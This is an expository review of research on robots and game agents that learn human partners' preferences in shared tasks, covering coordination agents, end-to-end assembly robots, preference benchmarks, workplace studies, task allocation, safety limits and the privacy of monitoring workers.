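The best evidence that an agent adapts is that it behaves differently with different partners. In *PopGen* (2026), when the partner filled and started the pot, the agent served about eight soups per game and added hardly any onions. When the partner only plated and served, the agent added about five onions and served nothing. An agent trained with copies of itself never added onions, so with the second partner nobody filled the pot. Li and colleagues replaced their agent's partner halfway through a game. The agent adjusted to the new partner, while a version without fixed share kept its old belief and scored lower.

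Three more studies from 2026 trained agents with artificial partners and then tested them with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalised the training partners for getting into certain situations, so that they learned other ways to work. In games with 40 people, the resulting agent had the highest scores in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery. Such an agent may be able to work with strangers without inferring their strategies.

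Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens when training their agent, then tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than the other agents, and people rated it more adaptable. In a separate test in 100 new kitchens, agents trained in only one kitchen failed. A robot trained in only one layout would have a similar problem in a factory that often rearranges its workstations.

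Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that no simulation can cover all human behaviour. They rewarded their agent for steering the team towards patterns of teamwork that scored well in training, and tested it with 30 people in teams of two people and one agent. Like the table-turning robot, the agent may lead people away from how they prefer to work.

### From the game to a factory or warehouse

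The method for inferring strategies is easier to transfer than the strategies themselves. Fixed share needs only a list of types and a prediction of the next action for each, so a robot could use it with types learned from the bookcase demonstrations. It would help when a worker changes the order of steps partway through.

The settings would have to change, however. With α at 0.4, the agent relies mostly on the last few actions. In the game those take a second or two, but a bookcase connection took about two minutes, and there were only 32. A robot with the same settings would discard most of what it had observed of the builder's order. The relative speeds of person and machine also differ. Li and colleagues slowed their agents to match people, whereas in the box-finishing experiment people spent most of their time waiting for the robot.

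The learned strategies describe ways to score points in a kitchen game. Carrying an onion takes no more effort than carrying a plate, so players have no reason to leave heavy work until last. The games with people lasted at most four minutes, too short for physical fatigue to matter. Cooks who collide lose a move, but a robot arm that hits a worker can injure them.

The agents also learn to maximise the team's score. Li and colleagues paid players a bonus for performance, so the players had a reason to want a high score too, but an employee may have no such reason. Over months of working together, an employee may also come to resent a style of help that seemed pleasant for a few minutes.

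These experiments also do not show that simulated partners can replace human demonstrations, because Li, Yang, Kang, Zhang and their colleagues compared their agents with others that were also trained without human data. An agent trained on recordings of even a few dozen players might have done better or worse with the same people.

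## Robots trained end to end on recorded teamwork

The cooking agent that Li and colleagues trained kept an explicit estimate of its partner's strategy, but a robot can also learn to work with a person without a separate model of them. Researchers record a worker alongside a robot that an operator steers by remote control. They then train a neural network to reproduce the operator's movements from the camera images, without defining features or sorting workers into types. If the operator had the robot fetch a screwdriver whenever the worker started on a new part of a chair, the network can learn to do the same from the images.

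This training is "end to end" because a single network turns the images directly into movements. The network is trained to imitate the operator, so it learns the operator's idea of good help, which may differ from the worker's.

### Three assembly tasks

In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on three assembly tasks, with 100 demonstrations of each. In Abstract Assembly, the person picks a block, and the robot has to fetch and place an equivalent one. In Mini-Chair, the person can start on either side of a small chair while the robot hands over screwdrivers and bolts. In Radio, the longest and most complex task, the robot places some parts itself, such as the speaker's mesh cover, and hands others to the person.

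The researchers compared two networks. π0.5, a vision-language-action model, had been trained at large scale on robot manipulation before it saw any of these tasks. The other network, a diffusion transformer, had no such earlier training. It produces movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Each network did the two shorter tasks 10 times at normal speed and 10 times at a higher speed, always with a person who was not in the training data.

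| Network | Abstract Assembly: steps completed, time | Mini-Chair: steps completed, time |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion transformer | 95%, 120 s | 50%, 318 s |
| Diffusion transformer, sped up | 100%, 84 s | 50%, 275 s |
| π0.5 | 100%, 71 s | 100%, 121 s |
| π0.5, sped up | 100%, 63 s | 100%, 125 s |

Speeding up π0.5 helped in Abstract Assembly, where the person has to wait while the robot fetches a block. It didn't help in Mini-Chair, because the robot can often fetch the next tool while the person is still working.

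In Mini-Chair, π0.5 finished the job every time. The diffusion transformer finished half its attempts and completed no steps in the others. It struggled to recognise which tool the person needed after they started on one side of the chair, and it often failed to pick up tools and bolts accurately. At normal speed it made 5.9 wrong commitments per attempt, such as grabbing the wrong screwdriver, compared with 0.1 for π0.5. Xu and colleagues think π0.5's earlier training made the difference, which is plausible, but the two networks also differ in design.

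This is weaker evidence about preferences than it may seem, because π0.5 only had to respond to a choice that was already visible, while the bookcase program had to predict choices before the builder made them.

### How a network learns to hand over too early

The researchers noticed that the robot sometimes held out an object before the person had reached for it. They traced this to action chunking, in which the network predicts a chunk of several movements at once. In their user study, each chunk had 16 movements.

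To illustrate the problem with a simplified example, suppose each chunk contains four movements. In one recording, the person works during steps 1 to 5 and holds out a hand at step 6, when the operator starts the handover. Each training example pairs the image from one step with the operator's four movements starting at that step.

| Step | What the image shows | Movements the network learns to predict |
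|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person working | Wait, wait, wait, wait |
| 2 | Person working | Wait, wait, wait, wait |
| 3 | Person working | Wait, wait, wait, hand over |
| 4 | Person working | Wait, wait, hand over, hand over |
| 5 | Person working | Wait, hand over, hand over, hand over |
| 6 | Hand held out | Hand over, hand over, hand over, hand over |

At steps 3, 4 and 5, the person isn't ready, but the training example already includes the handover. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage. The first five images look very similar, so the network learns that a person at work is sometimes about to receive a screwdriver.

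How much harm this does depends on the execution horizon, the number of movements the robot makes before it predicts again from a new image. If the robot carries out all four movements, three of the five waiting examples train it to move too soon. If it carries out two, only the example from step 5 does. Recording longer waits also makes the misleading examples rarer, but it doesn't remove them. Because a waiting robot makes many predictions, even a small risk per prediction adds up. If each prediction had a 1% chance of causing a false start, a robot that made 100 predictions while waiting would have a 63% chance of at least one false start. A false start can also move the arm to a position that is unusual in the recordings, and the network may go on to complete the handover from there.

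Researchers originally adopted chunking to solve the opposite problem. Robots that predicted one movement at a time could freeze during a pause, because nothing in the image showed that the pause was over. A network that predicts chunks can learn to pause for a certain number of steps and then move. That works for a robot working alone, but the time a worker needs to get ready varies.

The problem also occurs when no person is involved. In a simulation, the researchers trained π0.5 on 200 recordings of a robot that waits for a light to come on before it grabs a block. When they left the light off, the robot still made false starts.

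### Steering the robot towards waiting

The researchers' remedy changes how the robot chooses among the network's predictions, so it needs no new training. A program first finds the places where the robot's hand usually waited in the demonstrations. When the hand is near one of these places, chunks that keep it there get a higher reward, r, between 0 and 1. The program then aims to choose each chunk a with a probability proportional to

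P(a) × exp(λ r(a))

where P(a) is the network's own probability and λ, which the researchers set to 2, is the strength of the steering. Suppose the network gives a premature handover a probability of 30% and waiting 70%, with rewards of 0 and 1. Steering multiplies the weight of waiting by about 7.4, so the probability of the handover falls to 5%. In practice, the program draws 16 candidate chunks, favours the ones with higher rewards as it refines them, and carries out the best. It also pulls the hand back towards the waiting place if at least one candidate would stay there. Away from the waiting places, steering has no effect.

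The reward does not refer to the person. The robot leaves its waiting place only when the network gives the handover such a high probability that almost no candidate has the robot wait. If the network still gave waiting a 5% probability after the person had reached out, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of 16 independent candidates had the robot wait, and the robot would often hesitate. Xu and colleagues warn that the robot may never leave if the pull toward the waiting place is too strong.

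To test the remedy, they had the robot wait for five minutes, ready to hand something over, while a person sat still with their hands on the table. They repeated this eight times for each setting. Drift is the total distance the robot's hand moved when it should have been waiting.

| Movements between predictions | Premature handovers, unsteered | Premature handovers, steered | Drift, unsteered | Drift, steered |
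|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.04 m | 0.49 m |
| 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.29 m | 0.23 m |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.20 m | 0.24 m |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 2.06 m | 0.07 m |

Steering clearly reduced drift at the longer horizons, but premature handovers were common only when the robot carried out the whole chunk. When it carried out 12 movements or fewer, there were too few premature handovers to show much difference. A motionless person is also an easy case, since the researchers saw more false starts when people moved around.

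### The study with 16 people

Sixteen people, most with little experience with robots, then assembled the radio twice with the sped-up π0.5. In one condition the robot made a new prediction after every 4 movements, without steering, and in the other after every 12, with steering. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions.

Everyone finished the radio in both conditions. With the longer horizon and steering, people finished significantly faster, and the robot made significantly fewer errors that required someone to reset it. It made more errors that it could correct itself, such as missing an object and having to grasp again, but recovered from them quickly. Eleven of the 16 people preferred this version and described it as smoother and faster. The other five thought the short-horizon version was more accurate.

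Neither version handed anything over too early, so the study compares two working solutions to action leakage. The study doesn't show what steering contributes on its own, because no one used the longer horizon without steering. The speed and smoothness probably came from the longer horizon, which steering made safe to use.

With the longer horizon, however, the robot bumped into people's outstretched hands eight times across the 16 sessions, compared with once in the other condition. Most were light touches, and nobody was hurt. The collisions mostly happened when people held their hand higher than the demonstrators had, or near the edge of the camera's view. The network had learned where its demonstrators received objects, and this didn't fully carry over to new people.

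Questionnaire ratings didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and both had usability scores in the lower half of those for other systems. The researchers suspect the reason is the robot's failures, which occurred about once per radio. A robot in a factory would need to fail far less often.

### What the network gains and what it loses

The main advantage of end-to-end training is that nobody has to guess in advance what matters to workers. In the model-airplane study, one student seemed to be protecting fragile propellers, which none of the program's six features could represent. A network that works from images has no such list of features, so it could learn to be careful with propellers, but only if the recordings show people visibly taking care with them.

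Robots trained this way need a new set of recordings for each product. Xu and colleagues trained π0.5 on between 20 and 100 demonstrations of the radio task and tested each version five times with someone new. Twenty demonstrations were enough for it to handle the parts without errors, but it needed up to 60 to hand them over reliably. They suspect this is because its earlier training included no teamwork. Each demonstration also takes two people, one to work and one to steer the robot. The method therefore cannot be used for a product that a worker assembles only once, whereas the airplane program needed a single six-step demonstration.

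The network also doesn't store anyone's preferences in a form people can read. A program with explicit preference weights might show that a worker likes to leave heavy steps until last, and the worker could correct it. If π0.5 fetches the wrong screwdriver, it is hard to tell whether it misread the scene or learned a bad habit from the operator.

The robot also doesn't remember individual workers. In these three tasks, a single image was enough to infer what the person was doing, and the researchers leave memory to future work. If a worker started every chair on the left, the robot would still wait on the hundredth chair to see which side they chose. Steering also gives everyone the same timing, including people who would like the robot to hold out the screwdriver early.

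An, Yang and Katzschmann (2025), in *Robotic Assistant*, adapted another vision-language-action model, OpenVLA, for collaborative tasks and added a part that predicts the partner's intent. This makes one aspect of the person explicit again, but the predicted intent concerns the current task, not the partner's usual preferences.

### Putting the preference into the instruction

Since these models accept instructions in words, the simplest way to personalise one is to add the preference to the instruction. *LIBERO-PeRM* tests this in simulation with six models. Each receives a task, such as putting a mug on the table, and a preference, such as picking it up by the handle. The benchmark scores how well the robot satisfied the preference, and a failed task scores zero.

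Without further training, the models mostly ignored the preferences. π0.5, the best of them, completed 97.5% of tasks that came with a preference about movement, but scored only 24.4% for satisfying it. It would get the same score if every completed task earned 25%, the lowest score above zero. After training on demonstrations of the preferences, π0.5 scored 82.5% across all types of preference. When the layout of the scene changed but the tasks and preferences stayed the same, its score fell to 28.4%.

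The researchers also replaced some stated preferences with hints. The instruction might mention that the mug has just come out of the microwave, which implies that the robot should use the handle. The model trained only on preference demonstrations scored 42.6% on such prompts, and one that also trained on ordinary tasks scored 70.1%. So a model can learn to act on some preferences that are only implied. But the hint is still in the instruction, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can infer a preference from a person's earlier actions.

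Two other projects personalise different aspects of the robot's behaviour. *TacStyle* (2026) learns styles of movement from demonstrations, such as pushing a door slowly or forcefully, and lets the user ask for one in words. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) helps a model find the user's own cup among similar ones without retraining it, but doesn't try to learn finer preferences from a few demonstrations, which it leaves to future work. In all three projects, the robot does the manipulation by itself, so they don't show whether a personalised model would still time its help well when a person is doing half the job.

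### Using language models to infer preferences

A language model can also work out the preference and leave the movements to another program. *PARAssist* learns which tasks a person would rather give to the robot. A vision-language model watches the person and rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and remembering things. A small statistical model then compares the tasks the person did alone with the ones they asked the robot to do. When a request is vague, the program suggests several tasks and scores each by multiplying how well it fits the situation by how likely this person is to want help with it.

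In one scenario, a user had asked for help only with things that were out of reach, then said "help me with the laundry". The most frequent suggestion was to move a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. Across three such scenarios, at least one of the top two suggestions fitted both the user's past requests and the laundry task in 29 of 30 trials. Without the personal score, the suggestions missed the pattern in the user's past requests in more than half the trials in two of the scenarios.

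These ratings are a readable memory of the individual over the past seven days, which π0.5 lacks. However, the researchers designed the scenarios so that each user had one obvious pattern, and they tested the system only on videos and with members of their own research group. The system took about a minute on average to produce suggestions, or over 20 seconds in a faster, less accurate setting. That may be acceptable for laundry but is much too slow for deciding which screwdriver to fetch.

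*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) infers preferences from what people with paralysis say about an assistive robot. A language model interprets their comments using knowledge from occupational therapy, then writes a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that people can read and check. In a study with 10 people, this method took significantly less physical and mental effort than conventional preference learning, which asks users for many ratings or comparisons. The robot acts for its users instead of sharing a job with them.

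In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), people teach a system teamwork by acting out their part and explaining it aloud. A vision-language model turns the recording into a program of actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The system shows people what it has learned, and they correct it with further narrated demonstrations, without reading any code. Twenty people without programming experience taught it soccer tactics this way and refined the programs to match what they meant.

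In such a program, "wait until the hand is out" can be an explicit condition, so the robot can't start a handover while it should still be waiting, as it did with π0.5. The program still needs a reliable way to detect the hand, and someone has to list the possible actions beforehand. The soccer players were virtual, shown in a mixed-reality headset, and Kim and colleagues used a factory setting only to show that the approach is possible there.

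A robot may not need a language model to remember a stated preference. In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) had 12 people correct a real robot arm that was packing objects into a container. In one condition, the person gave a spoken instruction such as "3 cm from the fragile object", and simple keyword rules turned it into a position. In the other, the person guided a human expert who steered the arm remotely. In both conditions, the robot stored the result as a distance and direction from a particular object, and applied it again after the researchers rearranged the objects.

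The keyword rules did about as well as the expert for two of the three kinds of preference tested, though more people considered the expert reliable. Everything the robot stored is easy to read and change, but it can store only the relations its designers provided for, a limitation it shares with a fixed list of features. The participants also told the robot where things should go but did none of the packing themselves, so the robot never had to adapt to the order in which they worked.

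## Evidence from real workplaces and from workers

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far was a student, a volunteer or an online player. There appears to be no published trial in which employed assembly, warehouse or kitchen workers used a robot that had learned their preferences from their actions. One reason, according to Patel and Chernova, is that a proactive robot needs a long time with the same person, and such studies are costly and risky with real people. A factory would also have to let researchers record its staff, and put up with wrong deliveries while the robot learned.

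### Robots that already work near people

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that ran on a production line with no fence separating them from workers. The robots had learned tasks such as soldering from less than 20 minutes of real-world data per task. When a worker came to load materials or collect finished products, the robots slowed down or paused, then resumed on their own.

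This shows that learned robot behaviour can work on a factory floor, which removes one obstacle to a field trial. But the robots reacted in the same way to any worker's presence. The researchers took 37 measurements from three experienced workers for comparison, not to learn each worker's preferences. The robots also had little need to anticipate anyone's next step, since people only brought materials and took products away.

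*Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (Mol, Peternel and colleagues, 2025) describes ongoing work to design a robot that shares the job of blending, or smoothing out damage, in aircraft engine repair. The team combines academic research with the practical knowledge of people in the trade, and its aims include workers' wellbeing and making the job attractive. The work concerns the design of the robot and the task, not learning from a worker's actions.

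### Who takes part in the research

In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of robots that adjust their behaviour to people's ratings, comparisons, corrections or demonstrations. They screened 199 records from 2020 to 2025 and kept 20 studies, all of which involved real participants and measured both the robot and the people.

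Ten of the 20 studies are listed as pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and five as larger. Even in the larger studies, the participants did not represent the people the robots were meant for. Only three of the 20 are cited for industrial uses, and two of those are pilots. Researchers mostly collected feedback in computer simulations or mock-up workplaces. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured how safe people felt.

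Field trials may exist that the review did not include. Coroiu and colleagues searched a single database, excluded studies that measured effects in only one direction, and acknowledge that they may have missed work that uses other terms. Still, if trials with employed workers were common, the search would probably have found a few.

Their own experiment has similar limits. They recruited participants at two sites of a German research institute. Each participant wore a headset and sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a virtual robot delivered and removed the crates. Participants gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group could open the rating window at any time, while the program prompted the other group after every third crate. The robot did not learn from the ratings during the session, which lasted at most 15 minutes.

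Among the 44 people analysed, prompting produced more ratings (9.2 per person, compared with 5.2) without a measurable increase in mental effort. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the voluntary ones, and the voluntary ratings were a much better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that prompted people may have rated the robot too generously because the prompt appeared just as the robot completed a delivery. They also point out that the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient".

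A worker who clicks "yes" to get back to work may therefore teach a robot very little. If feedback is voluntary, some people never give any. The researchers excluded four participants who gave no ratings. A factory robot could not exclude such workers, so it would have to learn from what they do.

### Who should divide up the work

Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, studied how much say a person should have over how tasks are assigned. They recruited 24 people around a university campus. Each joined a mobile robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to fetch and build Lego kits. The participant assigned all the tasks, only their own tasks or none, and the robot assigned the rest. The robot always decided the order of the tasks.

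| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time | Assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant assigned everything | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant chose their own tasks | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot assigned everything | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the tasks (p < 0.001), although the researchers had expected people to like partial control best. In a second experiment, a human colleague replaced the robot, and people's ratings depended much less on who assigned the tasks.

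Planning accounts for 285 seconds of the 347-second difference between the slowest and fastest conditions. Participants had to plan on paper for three team members, and they did it only once, so they might have become faster with practice. I suspect the result reflects an unfamiliar scheduling chore more than how people feel when a machine gives them their tasks. Not everyone was happy to hand over the decision. One participant wrote: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Others wanted the robot to assign tasks but to let them override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

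By contrast, the actual workers in EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction*, a nomination for a 2022 award for practice-based research, liked deciding for themselves which tasks to give a robot. The 25 workers learned to share tasks with a robot arm in their own work environment. In one of two scenarios they made this choice themselves, and they felt more in control and more competent.

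The two results may not conflict, because the students compared making a plan under time pressure with receiving a good one from the robot, while the workers compared choosing for themselves with a fixed division of labour. Neither study included a robot that learned how people wanted to divide the work, so we can't tell whether the workers would have been content with a robot that usually guessed their preferences correctly, or whether they valued making the choice themselves.

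Experience with robots may also affect how much control people want. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (Fant-Male and Pieters, 2025), a survey of 80 publications, describes a study in which experienced users were happy to set a robot's speed and distance by hand, while novices preferred the system to choose. If that is typical, studies with students will tend to underestimate how much control a skilled assembler wants. The survey also cites research in which industry workers supported "adaptive, flexible and self-optimising assembly systems", though that research covered a limited range of people. Support for adaptive systems in general does not show that workers would agree to work beside one that studies their habits. Recent surveys or interviews that ask industrial workers about this seem to be missing, as the field trials are.

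### Preferred tasks and idle time

The 2015 schedules did not consider which tasks people liked. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 18 people said whether they would rather fetch kits or build them. Fourteen chose building. The robot then followed their preference, ignored it or did the opposite. People preferred the robot that followed their preference, and preferred one that ignored it to one that worked against it (p < 0.001 for both).

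But workload also affected their opinions. The robot happened to give people more work when it went against their preferences (448 seconds on average) than when it followed them (373 seconds). On most questions, people who had more work also rated the team more highly. The researchers therefore ran another experiment that varied preferred tasks and workload separately, while keeping the total time about the same. People gave better ratings when they got the tasks they liked, and also when they were busier. When they had both, they felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although it was no faster.

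A robot that learns which steps a worker dislikes and takes them over could therefore leave the worker less satisfied if they have nothing else to do. The risk is smaller when the robot only fetches parts, because the worker still does all the assembly. Gombolay and colleagues caution that their participants were young adults from a campus, and that workers with chronic fatigue may welcome idle time. They recommend repeating the study in several factories.

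### Help that makes the job slower

People may also accept a slower job if it takes less effort. In the brick-tower experiment by Arreghini and colleagues, the 18 participants were fastest alone, but 67% liked unasked help from the robot best, and only one preferred to work without the robot. The help probably lengthened the task because participants had to wait for the robot. But it saved them from getting up, since one brick in every layer of the tower lay on the far side of the table. On a seven-point scale, they rated the physical demand at 3.2 when alone and 1.6 with unasked help.

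The participants wanted the robot's help, but not unconditionally. In the earlier experiment that this one builds on, most people preferred to control when the robot helped. Arreghini and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their harder task, in which participants had to remember colours and retrieve bricks, and partly to the smoother interaction that a hidden human operator made possible. A robot that made its own predictions would get some wrong, and more people might then prefer to ask for help.

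Patel and Chernova's definition of a useful robot helps to explain how slower help can be better. They compare what happens with the robot to what would have happened without it:

benefit = ΔV − ΔC

ΔV is the change in the value of what gets done, and ΔC is the change in its cost, including human effort. Suppose a robot adds 20 seconds to a job but saves the worker seven walks across the room. The product is the same, so ΔV is zero. If each second counts as 1 point of cost and the effort of each walk counts as 5, then ΔC is 20 − 35 = −15, and the robot is worth 15 points. For an employer who counts only time, the robot is worth −20 points. The worker and the employer could therefore disagree about whether to keep the robot even if they agreed on every measurement.

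### When a preference conflicts with another aim

Disagreements like this are likely in any real workplace. A worker may want to leave a heavy part until last, when their back is tired and lifting it is hardest. Another may want the robot to drill right beside their hands. The employer may need the steps done in an order that keeps the next station supplied.

One reason to follow the worker anyway is that the worker may know something the program doesn't, like the student who seemed to be protecting the propellers. The worker also bears the effort and boredom of the job. Gombolay and colleagues warn in the 2015 paper that taking control away from workers may alienate them and eventually damage productivity, even if the new schedule is more efficient at first. Their 2017 paper adds a practical reason to leave some decisions with people. They stopped a team of fetchers and builders partway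 through and asked participants what each member was doing. Participants who had chosen their own tasks made 0.67 errors on average, compared with 2.13 for those whose robot had assigned everything. Someone who has lost track of the job will find it hard to take over when the robot fails.

The case for limits is that workers can misjudge their own interests and that their choices can also harm other people. A worker may not notice the strain of a habit until it causes an injury. In the 2015 experiment, Gombolay and colleagues found signs that participants who could direct the robot monopolised its time, although inexperience might also explain this. A robot trained on those participants' choices would learn to neglect the assistant.

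Designers normally ensure safety with a hard limit that no preference can override. Coroiu and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 10218-2, which sets requirements for robots that share a space with people, such as limits on power and force. In their virtual workshop, the robot stopped whenever it came within a metre of anyone, so feedback could change its behaviour only beyond that distance.

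In *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications*, Yusuf, Nasir and Khan (2026) define three circles around a worker that could limit how close a robot comes: the space the task needs, the space within reach of outstretched arms, and the space the worker would cover in a fall. The largest circle is the safest but leaves the robot the least room to help. They propose that the robot choose between the circles according to the situation, and have tested their framework only in simulation. A worker who likes to have the robot close would want the smallest circle, but that preference does not make them less likely to fall.

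Ergonomics and output are harder to express as limits, so a designer might subtract a penalty from the worker's reward:

combined score = worker's score − λ × strain

where λ sets how much strain matters. In the first three-step job, the heavy-last worker scored 4.5 for fitting the wing last and 2.5 for fitting it first. Suppose that fitting it last causes 3 units of strain and fitting it first causes 1, and that λ is 1.5.

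| Learned weights | Wing last | Wing first | Robot prepares for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 | 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 | Wing first |
| All doubled | 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 | 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 | Wing last |

Doubling the weights made no difference when the robot only had to predict the worker's order, but it can now change whether the robot follows the worker's wishes or the ergonomist's advice. Maximum-entropy inference determines a scale for the weights when people sometimes stray from their best order, but that scale reflects how consistently they act. A worker with fixed habits would therefore get more influence than one who varies the order, even if the second worker cares more.

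A robot can avoid some of this trouble by treating the employer's target as a condition that every schedule must meet. For their 2017 experiments, Gombolay and colleagues generated many schedules and picked ones that took about equally long but contained different numbers of preferred tasks. They did this to make the comparison fair, but a workplace robot could use a similar method. It could discard every schedule that is too slow or too strenuous, then use the one the worker likes best among the rest. No one would have to weigh a worker's liking for a task against seconds of output. But the worker's wishes will count for little if the target is so tight that only one schedule meets it.

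*Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) combines the aims more directly. Its planner allocates and schedules tasks based on both how well the person is performing and whether they prefer to lead or follow. This lets the robot represent the wish for control that some participants expressed in the box-finishing experiment.

### Several people and one robot

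Workers also share robots. Gombolay and colleagues note in the 2017 paper that factory teams develop their own ways of working, so someone from another team may need time to adjust before replacing a member. A robot that has learned one team's habits could make that adjustment harder.

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that a robot should weigh people's reasons as well as their wishes. Each option and each reason is an "argument" with a base score τ between 0 and 1, and arguments can support or attack one another. The robot adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E. The argument's final strength σ is then

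σ = τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²) if E is positive

σ = τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²) otherwise

In an invented example, one worker wants the robot to drill now because loose screws may fall out (a score of 0.6). A colleague wants it to wait because their hands are close by (0.8). Each reason supports one option and attacks the other, and both options start at 0.5. Then the robot sees the colleague step back, and this observation (0.9) attacks the colleague's reason.

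| | Colleague close by | Colleague steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of "hands are close by" | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Strength of "drill now" | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Strength of "wait" | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The robot waits at first and drills once the colleague has moved. It needs no training data to do this, and either worker can see which reason determined its choice. This is an advantage over averaging two sets of learned weights, which might satisfy neither worker and give them no explanation.

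The result depends on scores that someone has to choose, though. If the loose screws had a score of 0.85, the robot would drill while the colleague's hands were still close by. A reason that concerns injury should therefore be a hard limit, not something to be weighed against other reasons. Civit and colleagues analyse how the base scores change the outcome in a case where an assistive robot mediates between a caregiver and a care recipient during a frailty test. They do not cover factories, where one party may be the other's manager. If the manager sets the scores, the procedure could look fair even though the manager always wins.

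The method also needs people to state their reasons. A robot could learn from recordings that two colleagues want different things, but it would have to ask them why.

### Recording people at work

Robots can learn preferences from ordinary work without asking workers questions, but this requires recording the workers. The action sequence that lets a robot predict a worker's next step also shows how fast the worker is, how often they make mistakes and when they take a break. Fant-Male and Pieters discuss "human digital twins", stored models of a particular worker's traits, abilities and preferences that a system updates automatically. They say storing such information over time raises significant ethical and regulatory questions, which researchers frequently ignore.

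Some systems monitor much more than workers' actions. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) describes a robot that responds to a person's pupil size and distance from the robot. People reported more comfort and trust with it, but each assembly task took only 45 seconds, so the study can't show how they would feel about having their eyes measured for a whole shift. Yusuf and colleagues want a robot to infer a worker's emotions and motivation, and suggest using cameras to read facial expressions and a headset to record brain activity. If the worker seems stressed, the safety system might stop the robot, and the worker could then have to explain to a supervisor why production had halted.

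Monitoring can also benefit the worker. Fant-Male and Pieters describe an assembly study in which a robot matched its speed to the worker's, using heart measurements to track stress. Production stayed high and stress fell. The same measurements would be sensitive if an employer had them, and they note that letting employers recognize workers' emotions raises serious privacy, legal and ethical concerns.

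Coroiu and colleagues write that monitoring and AI methods for such robots must comply with the European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation. All participants in their own experiment gave written consent after being told how the researchers would protect their data. Consent means less at work than in an experiment that volunteers can freely leave, because an employee who refuses may worry about seeming uncooperative and may have no other station to go to.

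The choice of learning method affects how much data a robot has to store. A robot that sorts workers into types needs detailed recordings of the original demonstrators, but for a new worker it can keep just a few probabilities and delete them at the end of the shift. Transferred weights are also compact, but they describe one person and are useful only if the robot keeps them from one job to the next. End-to-end training needs video of people at work for every new product. Researchers mostly compare the methods on accuracy and time, and rarely on these data requirements, which could determine which method a workforce would accept.
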